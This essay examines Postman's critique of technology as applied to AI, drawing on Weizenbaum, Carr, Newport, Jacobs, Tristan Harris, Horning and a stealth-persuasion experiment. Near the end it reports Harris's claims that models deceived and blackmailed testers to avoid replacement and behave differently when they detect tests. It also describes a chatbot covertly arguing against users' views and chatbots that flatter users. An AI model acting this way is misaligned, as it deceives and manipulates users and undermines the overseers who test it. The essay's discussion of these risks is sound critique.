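In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*, Weizenbaum argued that people should keep some tasks for themselves even if a computer could do them. Postman's list concerns a different belief, that calculation is better than human judgment at those tasks. The following study tests that belief in a field where mistakes matter, though neither Postman nor Carr discusses it.

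In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI described a study, published that month in *Science*, that compared its diagnostic system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. The physicians were right 36% of the time, even though they could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

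Those differences are large, and the second comparison shows that they extend beyond medical puzzles. A critic who cites Postman to argue that doctors' judgment is generally more accurate than machines' now faces strong evidence to the contrary, at least in diagnosis.

But the belief on Postman's list is that calculation is better than human judgment in *every* respect, and the study covers only diagnosis. A diagnosis is right or wrong, and somebody can usually find out which. Whether a woman of eighty-five should have an operation that may give her another year depends on what she wants from the year, so the decision can't be checked against a known answer. In hiring or sentencing, people disagree about what a good decision is. The physicians in the study were also generalists, while in practice a specialist would probably see many of the hardest cases.

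In the chapter on medicine in *Technopoly*, Postman says that instruments, beginning with the stethoscope, led doctors to treat the disease more than the patient and to trust machines over the patient's own account. His worry isn't mainly about accuracy, so an accurate AI wouldn't remove it and could make it worse. Still, a patient with a rare disease would reasonably accept a good deal of coldness to get the right diagnosis.

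In Christianity Today's *Nicholas Carr on AI Doctors and Internet Edgelords*, Carr says that algorithms can sometimes detect things in X-rays that radiologists miss. He proposes that an algorithm and a well-trained doctor work together, with the doctor in the central role, but he fears that hospitals will drop the doctor to save money.

Microsoft's figures make the doctor's central role harder to defend than Carr suggests. A physician who would be right 36% of the time alone, and who keeps their own answer whenever the AI disagrees, will still be right 36% of the time. If the physician always accepts the AI's answer, accuracy rises to 83%, but the physician adds nothing to it. To do better than the AI alone, the physician has to recognize when it is wrong, as it is in 17% of cases. Shaw and Nave found that people with a chatbot usually followed its wrong answers, though they didn't test doctors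 on medical cases, and doctors may do better. The best argument for Carr's arrangement may be that a patient needs someone who will take responsibility for the decision.

### Newport and the resistance to AI

Postman thought technopoly had made alternatives to itself invisible. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about work and attention, argued in The New Yorker's *It's Time to Dismantle the Technopoly* (2023) that this was changing. He says technopoly gripped American culture in 2016, when he published a newspaper column questioning whether people need a strong social-media brand to find work. By 2023 he saw more resistance. His *Standing Up to Technology* (2023) mentions the Surgeon General's doubts about letting children use social media and the Writers Guild of America's ban on certain uses of AI in making television shows.

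He calls the new attitude techno-selectionism, meaning that people weigh a tool's harms and benefits before they accept it. He says only that it is "becoming more viable", and technopoly evidently still exists if the culture still needs to dismantle it. He claims that technopoly was weakening, which is easier to defend than saying it was over.

AI and hostility to it both spread widely over the next three years. Pearce describes universities trying to adopt AI while students boo it at their graduations. An NBC survey found a favorability rating of minus 44 for AI among people aged 18 to 34, and people earning over $200,000 were one of the few groups that viewed it favorably. The Spectator describes a growing anti-technology culture and notes that Paul Kingsnorth's *Against the Machine* became a bestseller. Kingsnorth draws on Jacques Ellul, Wendell Berry and Simone Weil, so even this anti-technology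 culture doesn't necessarily come from Postman.

Newport was partly right by Postman's own definition. Students who boo AI can imagine doing without it, so their situation looks more like what Postman called technocracy, in which older beliefs survive but are threatened by the demands of technology. But a technology can keep spreading among people who dislike it. The screenwriters won limits because they had a union and could strike, and most students and office workers have no comparable power over the AI their institutions adopt. The Spectator adds that the market absorbs dissent so well that a critique of technology becomes another product.

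### Jacobs and the Standard Critique

Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar, had already doubted that such criticism achieves anything. In *From Tech Critique to Ways of Living* (The New Atlantis, 2021), he describes what he calls the Standard Critique of Technology, which he attributes in a blog post, *Cosmotechnics*, to Albert Borgmann, Ursula Franklin, Ivan Illich and Postman. In his summary, they argue that we live in a technopoly, where powerful technologies dominate and reshape the people they are supposed to serve, and that we should therefore choose tools that serve good human ends. Jacobs uses Postman's word a little loosely, since Postman was describing a culture's beliefs as much as the power of its machines.

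Jacobs thinks the critique is correct but has done nothing to slow the technologies it describes, partly because the critics only hint at what a good life would look like. He turns to the philosopher Yuk Hui, who uses the word "cosmotechnics" for the way a culture's technical activities fit its picture of the moral and natural order. Hui's view allows for many cosmotechnics, and Jacobs is drawn to a Daoist one. The *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, illustrates it with the story of a butcher who has used the same knife for nineteen years without sharpening it, because he cuts through the natural gaps in the ox and never forces the blade. His skill is also a way of living in accord with things. Jacobs says that people can describe cosmotechnics in general terms but can only practice it locally, which leaves each community free to adapt it.

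Jacobs's charge that the critique changed nothing is hard to test, because nobody knows how people would have used technology if Postman and the others had never written. Calling the critique vague is also a little unfair to Postman, who proposed a whole curriculum around the story of humanity's ascent. Jacobs's own alternative is open to the objection that Chinese companies build AI as eagerly as American ones do, so a country can inherit Daoism without applying it to AI. Jacobs could reply that people have to practice a tradition before it changes anything. One of Newport's readers cited the Amish as techno-selectionists. Amish communities can decide together which tools to admit because they already agree on how they want to live, while someone who has only read Postman or Jacobs has to make those decisions alone.

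## Distraction and the questions to ask of AI: Tristan Harris

Tristan Harris wants whole countries to decide together which technologies to allow, much as Amish communities do. He founded the Center for Humane Technology and appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about social media, but he now speaks mostly about AI. He and his colleagues draw mainly on Postman's 1985 book about television, *Amusing Ourselves to Death*.

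### Orwell and Huxley

Postman begins that book by comparing two novels about people who have lost their freedom. In George Orwell's *1984*, a government rules through surveillance, censorship and pain. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, people have so many pleasures that nobody needs to force them to do anything. Postman says Orwell feared that someone would ban books, while Huxley feared that nobody would want to read one. He thought Huxley had come closer to describing the United States. Trousdale points out in *The Price of Mass Amusement* that Huxley's warning is harder to accept, because it leaves people with no oppressor to blame.

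Postman believed that television had made entertainment the normal way to present any subject, even serious ones. He says *Sesame Street* teaches children to love school only if school is like *Sesame Street*. In his view, television preachers turn a demanding religion into an easy one, and candidates for office learn from commercials to sell a soothing image of themselves. News makes viewers feel informed, but mostly through fragments they can do nothing about. In a radio obituary, Paul Ingles quotes Postman's term for this, a "peek-a-boo world" in which events appear briefly and then vanish.

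A government or company can watch people and amuse them at the same time. Postman wrote that in Huxley's version of the future, Big Brother doesn't watch us, because we choose to watch him. That was true of a television set in 1985, which couldn't see who was in the room. But a chatbot that plays a friend can please its users while its owner stores everything they confide, so anyone who applies Postman to AI needs to consider Orwell's fear of surveillance as well as Huxley's fear of distraction.

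### From television to chatbots

The Center devoted the March 6, 2025 episode of its podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*, to Postman. Harris's guests were Sean Illing, who hosts a Vox podcast, and Lance Strate, a professor who had studied under Postman. The episode's page, the Center for Humane Technology's *The Man Who Predicted the Downfall of Thinking* (2025), calls Postman's insights "eerily prophetic" in an age of smartphones, social media and AI. According to a digest on Castbox, Your Undivided Attention's *The Man Who Predicted the Downfall of Thinking* (2025), Illing and Strate, rather than Harris, explained Postman's main concepts, such as technopoly and the glut of information. The episode shows that Harris thinks Postman matters, but it is weak evidence of what Harris takes from Postman's work.

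When Harris speaks for himself elsewhere, he borrows surprisingly little from Postman. In October 2025 he gave the Alfred Korzybski Memorial Lecture, on "The Narrow Path to a Humane AI Future". The Media Ecology Association co-sponsored it, according to the Institute of General Semantics' *AKML & Symposium* (2025). In the Center for Humane Technology's *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025), he placed the lecture "in the lineage of" Postman, Marshall McLuhan and several others. In a conversation with the writer Tobias Rose-Stockwell, released that November as Your Undivided Attention's *Feed Drop* (2025), he credited Postman with the saying "clarity is courage" but gave no source.

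The argument is mostly Harris's own. In *The Narrow Path*, a TED talk he gave that April, Harris (2025) said that people had failed to face the downsides of social media, which led to a preventable catastrophe, and that he didn't want them to repeat the mistake with AI. He told Rose-Stockwell that social media was the first "runaway AI", because its software optimized for engagement and as a result made people lonely and divided them politically. He sees the same pressure in chatbots. When ChatGPT answers a question and then offers to turn the answer into a table or diagram, he calls the offer "chat bait", a phrase he took from a magazine writer. He also says that an AI that disagrees with its users competes poorly with one that flatters them.

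This is a large change from Postman, who thought television would trivialize the news no matter who owned the station or how it made money. Harris looks first at incentives, and expects a technology to do less damage if companies' incentives change. Rose-Stockwell objected that Harris had spent years criticizing businesses that depend on advertising, yet ChatGPT was selling subscriptions. Harris replied that OpenAI's real goal is artificial general intelligence. To get there it needs users, who bring in revenue, impress investors and supply training data, and it spends the money on engineers and computers for the next model.

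The reply is plausible, but it makes almost anything that attracts users look suspicious. Harris concedes that the table may be useful. Someone who gets the table, finishes the job and closes the laptop isn't much like a viewer who can't stop watching. Flattery is a better example because it keeps people coming back without helping them.

"Runaway" is also misleading. The software that ranks social media posts did roughly what companies designed it to do, which was hold people's attention, and the companies could have changed that goal. An AI system that works against the company that made it is a different problem and needs different remedies.

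### Words and pictures

Trousdale argues more directly for extending Postman's critique in an essay for After Babel, the newsletter of social psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Haidt writes in his introduction that Postman blamed television for turning the United States into a technopoly, though Postman traced technopoly to 1910, well before homes had televisions. Trousdale himself stays close to the book. He thinks television and social media both offer instant information and constant amusement, and that these make public debate worse and culture more trivial.

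He also recognizes that the two media differ. Everyone now has a camera, so people perform as well as watch, and algorithms tailor what each person sees to their tastes. Television viewers at least watched the same trivial programs together. The free-speech group FIRE (2023) likewise suggests that people who spend their time on different platforms come to interpret reality very differently. Front Porch Republic's *Amusement Goes Supernova* (2026) says that such differences from the television age are as illuminating as the similarities.

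Trousdale gives AI much less attention. In his closing paragraphs, he says that people stop thinking for themselves when they let algorithms write for them, and lose real connection when algorithms manage their relationships. He treats an LLM as one more algorithm, like the one that arranges a feed. Yet he has just quoted Postman's warning against "rear-view mirror" thinking, such as seeing a car as only a fast horse, and by that standard AI needs its own analysis.

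Such an analysis would have to start with the medium of LLMs, which is largely text. Much of Postman's case against television rests on the difference between words and pictures. Readers can follow and dispute the claims in a printed argument, but a candidate's handsome face isn't true or false. Chatbot users read and write, and they can ask the chatbot for the best objection to whatever it has just told them. In this respect a chatbot seems closer to print than to television.

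But Postman also admired print for reasons that count against chatbots. Print was slow. Writers had to observe and revise, and readers had to work through what they wrote. An LLM produces a finished paragraph in seconds, so a well-made paragraph no longer shows that anyone thought about it. Postman wouldn't have excused a machine because it used text, either. He blamed the telegraph, which carried only words, for the idea that information is worth having just because it is new.

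The comparison with the telegraph partly favors chatbots. Postman complained that the telegraph brought people news they hadn't asked for and couldn't act on. A chatbot usually answers a question somebody had a reason to ask. A tenant who wants to know how much notice a landlord must give can use the answer the same afternoon, if it is correct.

Postman's argument fits AI-generated video with hardly any change. In autumn 2025 Meta released Vibes and OpenAI released Sora, both apps for short AI-generated clips. Harris calls them "AI slop apps" and says OpenAI had no need to build a competitor to TikTok. Critics of AI-generated text have to rely on what Postman said about effort and context, because most of what he said about images doesn't apply.

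### Seven questions about a companion chatbot

The March 2025 episode ends with a list of questions for judging any new technology. In substance, they are:

1. What would the technology fix?
2. Who actually has that problem?
3. Which fresh difficulties will it bring?
4. Who could get hurt?
5. How will it change the way people use words?
6. How will it shift power?
7. Which other media could people use instead?

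Postman sometimes asked six questions instead of seven. He gave a talk at Harvard in September 1999 titled *Six Questions Everyone Should Ask About Technology* (Berkman Klein Center, 1999). He also asked six at Calvin University, where he said the answers mattered less than the questions, according to the university's page on the talk. The website Grandparents of Media Literacy gives his first question as "What is the problem to which this technology is the solution?"

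Suppose a lonely fifteen-year-old talks every night to an app that plays an affectionate friend. The app addresses a real problem, loneliness, and may relieve it for an hour. The second question is more revealing, because the company has a problem too. Harris and his co-host, Aza Raskin, say that companies want young users because people tend to stay with the products they start on. Intimate conversations are also training data that competitors don't have. So the app may solve the company's problem even if the teenager is just as lonely a year later.

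The app is pleasant because it is always available and rarely disagrees, but these qualities also cause the new problems. Someone who gets used to them may find classmates harder to get along with. Harris fears "attachment disorders" in children and also mentions adults who lose touch with reality because a chatbot keeps confirming what they already believe.

The Center for Humane Technology's podcast *Your Undivided Attention* discusses Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who, in the Center's account, took his own life with ChatGPT's help. His parents sued OpenAI. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so working out who is at risk requires looking at how people use a product as well as how its maker describes it.

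Postman's question about language is particularly useful here because, if the teenager calls the app a friend, the word may come to mean someone who is always free and never needs anything in return. Postman made the same complaint about applying the word "belief" to thermostats. The question about power draws attention to the company's ability to change the friend's personality, raise its price or shut it down, which users may forget.

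The last question leads to other designs. Harris wants companions that don't pretend to be human, and tutoring software that makes teachers better without replacing them. A youth club is also an alternative, though companies may have little reason to suggest it.

The questions about ownership, power and language point to things a parent choosing an app could easily miss, but the list is less useful for deciding. Only the first question is about benefits, and none is about how likely a harm is or how many people it affects. A parent would need to know whether one user in ten comes to depend on the app or one in a hundred thousand. For a child's safety, the answers matter more than Postman acknowledged at Calvin.

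The list also has no question about a system that acts against its developers' intentions. A television set does what its makers built it to do, so Postman had little reason to ask. Harris does raise this risk, saying that AI models have deceived people and tried to blackmail them in tests where they faced replacement. He reports that Anthropic found less blackmail when it tested Claude 4.5, but adds that models behave differently when they detect a test, which makes good results harder to trust. The question about new problems is broad enough to cover all this, but it wouldn't prompt anyone to look for it. An eighth question might be how anyone would find out if the system did something its makers had tried to prevent.

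### Horning's objections and the Center's proposals

The critic Rob Horning has deeper doubts about Postman, starting with his view of human nature. Postman follows Huxley in saying that people will come to love the technologies that undo their ability to think. Horning objects that Postman simply presumes people would rather feel than think. The assumption also means that his book can't reach the people who need its warning, because they prefer distraction to reading it. Postman even declared that Americans would not shut down any part of their technological apparatus.

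Horning is right that Postman doesn't establish this preference. Television's popularity shows that people enjoy amusement, but not that they want nothing else. Harris's podcast is a small counterexample, since he says it has millions of listeners, and the conversation with Rose-Stockwell lasts 65 minutes and contains few jokes. Still, Postman needs only the weaker claim that many people take the easy option when it is always available, and everyday phone use provides some evidence for that.

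Horning also says that Postman neglects capitalism. Postman describes technologies as forces that sweep over a society, but they come out of political struggles and economic incentives. A critic who leaves these out can't explain why companies built one thing and not another. Harris clearly does better here, although he and Raskin say it annoys them when people reduce the companies' motives to profit. They think the companies are racing for dominance, and that each fears living under the power of whichever wins. Horning might well reply that a race for market share, paid for by investors who expect a return, is capitalism. The Center wants to change this system's incentives, while Horning regards the system as the larger problem.

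Horning also objects that Postman treats resistance as each person's private struggle against bad habits. Postman's remedy does rely on personal habits and schooling. Horning sees a religious pattern in it, in which people recognize their sinfulness and return to old institutions for protection. He wants people to set limits on technology together, through politics.

The Center's program largely meets this objection. Harris told Rose-Stockwell that he wants:

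- laws that make AI companies liable for harm
- restrictions on AI companions for children
- mandatory testing and transparency
- protection for whistleblowers
- a definition of a healthy relationship between people and machines
- a minimal agreement with China on the worst risks

None of these requires believing that people love distraction. Testing and whistleblower protection also address the risk that Postman's questions don't cover, because they help outsiders learn what a system does even if its makers don't want to disclose it.

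Liability is the weakest of the proposals by the Center's own account. Raskin says the prize is too large for lawsuits to deter companies, which treat them as collateral damage. If so, ordinary damages won't change their behavior much, and legislators would need to make the penalties far larger or restrict the product directly. Restricting AI companions is easier to defend for children than for adults, who can reasonably claim the right to choose their companions.

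Harris also relies heavily on clarity to get people to act. He says they aren't acting mainly because they don't collectively see where AI is heading, and that those who call the outcome inevitable are "casting a spell". Postman ended *Amusing Ourselves to Death* with a similar hope, that to ask questions about a medium "is to break the spell". Harris doesn't cite the line, so he may not have drawn on it.

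But his own account of the race suggests that clarity isn't enough. He says that some people who build AI already expect disaster and carry on because they think someone else will build it if they stop. Harris points to the Montreal Protocol as an answer. Under it, about 190 countries phased out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. They could do so partly because cheap substitutes existed, as Harris and Rose-Stockwell agreed. An AI companion that doesn't pretend to be human may be such a substitute, but it is harder to think of one for a country that wants the most powerful AI for its army.

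### Criti-hype and the persuasion experiment

Horning also accuses critics in Postman's tradition of criti-hype. Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology, coined the word in 2021 for criticism that accepts a technology's advertised powers and presents them as dangers. His example is the fear that targeted advertisements control people's minds. Advertising companies also say their ads work extremely well, so critics who fear them are repeating the sales pitch. Horning adds that fears of an all-powerful AI distract from biased data and automated decisions.

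Some of what Harris says fits the description of criti-hype. To show how much of the economy AI companies might take over, he repeats Elon Musk's claim that one Tesla robot will be a $25 trillion product. But criti-hype is a mistake only when the advertised power is exaggerated, so a critic has to check each claim separately. In 2025 Harris said that Claude was writing 70 to 90% of the code at Anthropic. That could have passed for an advertisement, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

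Researchers have tested the claim that AI can quietly change what people think. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against the users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

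The first figure supports Vinsel, because a critic who warned that chatbots were secretly changing people's politics would have been advertising a power that this one barely had. The second figure doesn't support him, since 21 points from one conversation is a very large effect, and a company could truthfully boast of it. The comparison also doesn't show that secrecy caused the difference, because the hidden arguments appeared only when the policy happened to come up. In the earlier study of a secretly biased writing assistant, people did shift toward its side, and all of them were writing about the question on which it was biased.

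The experiment also measured opinions, whereas Postman was mainly concerned with attention and habits of thought. He believed television changed people whichever side a program took. The study would have recorded no change in someone whose view of the policy stayed the same, even if they had spent the eight weeks asking the chatbot before thinking for themselves. To test Postman's idea on chatbots, researchers would have to compare people who use them for months with people who don't, and look at what they read and how long they stay with a hard problem.
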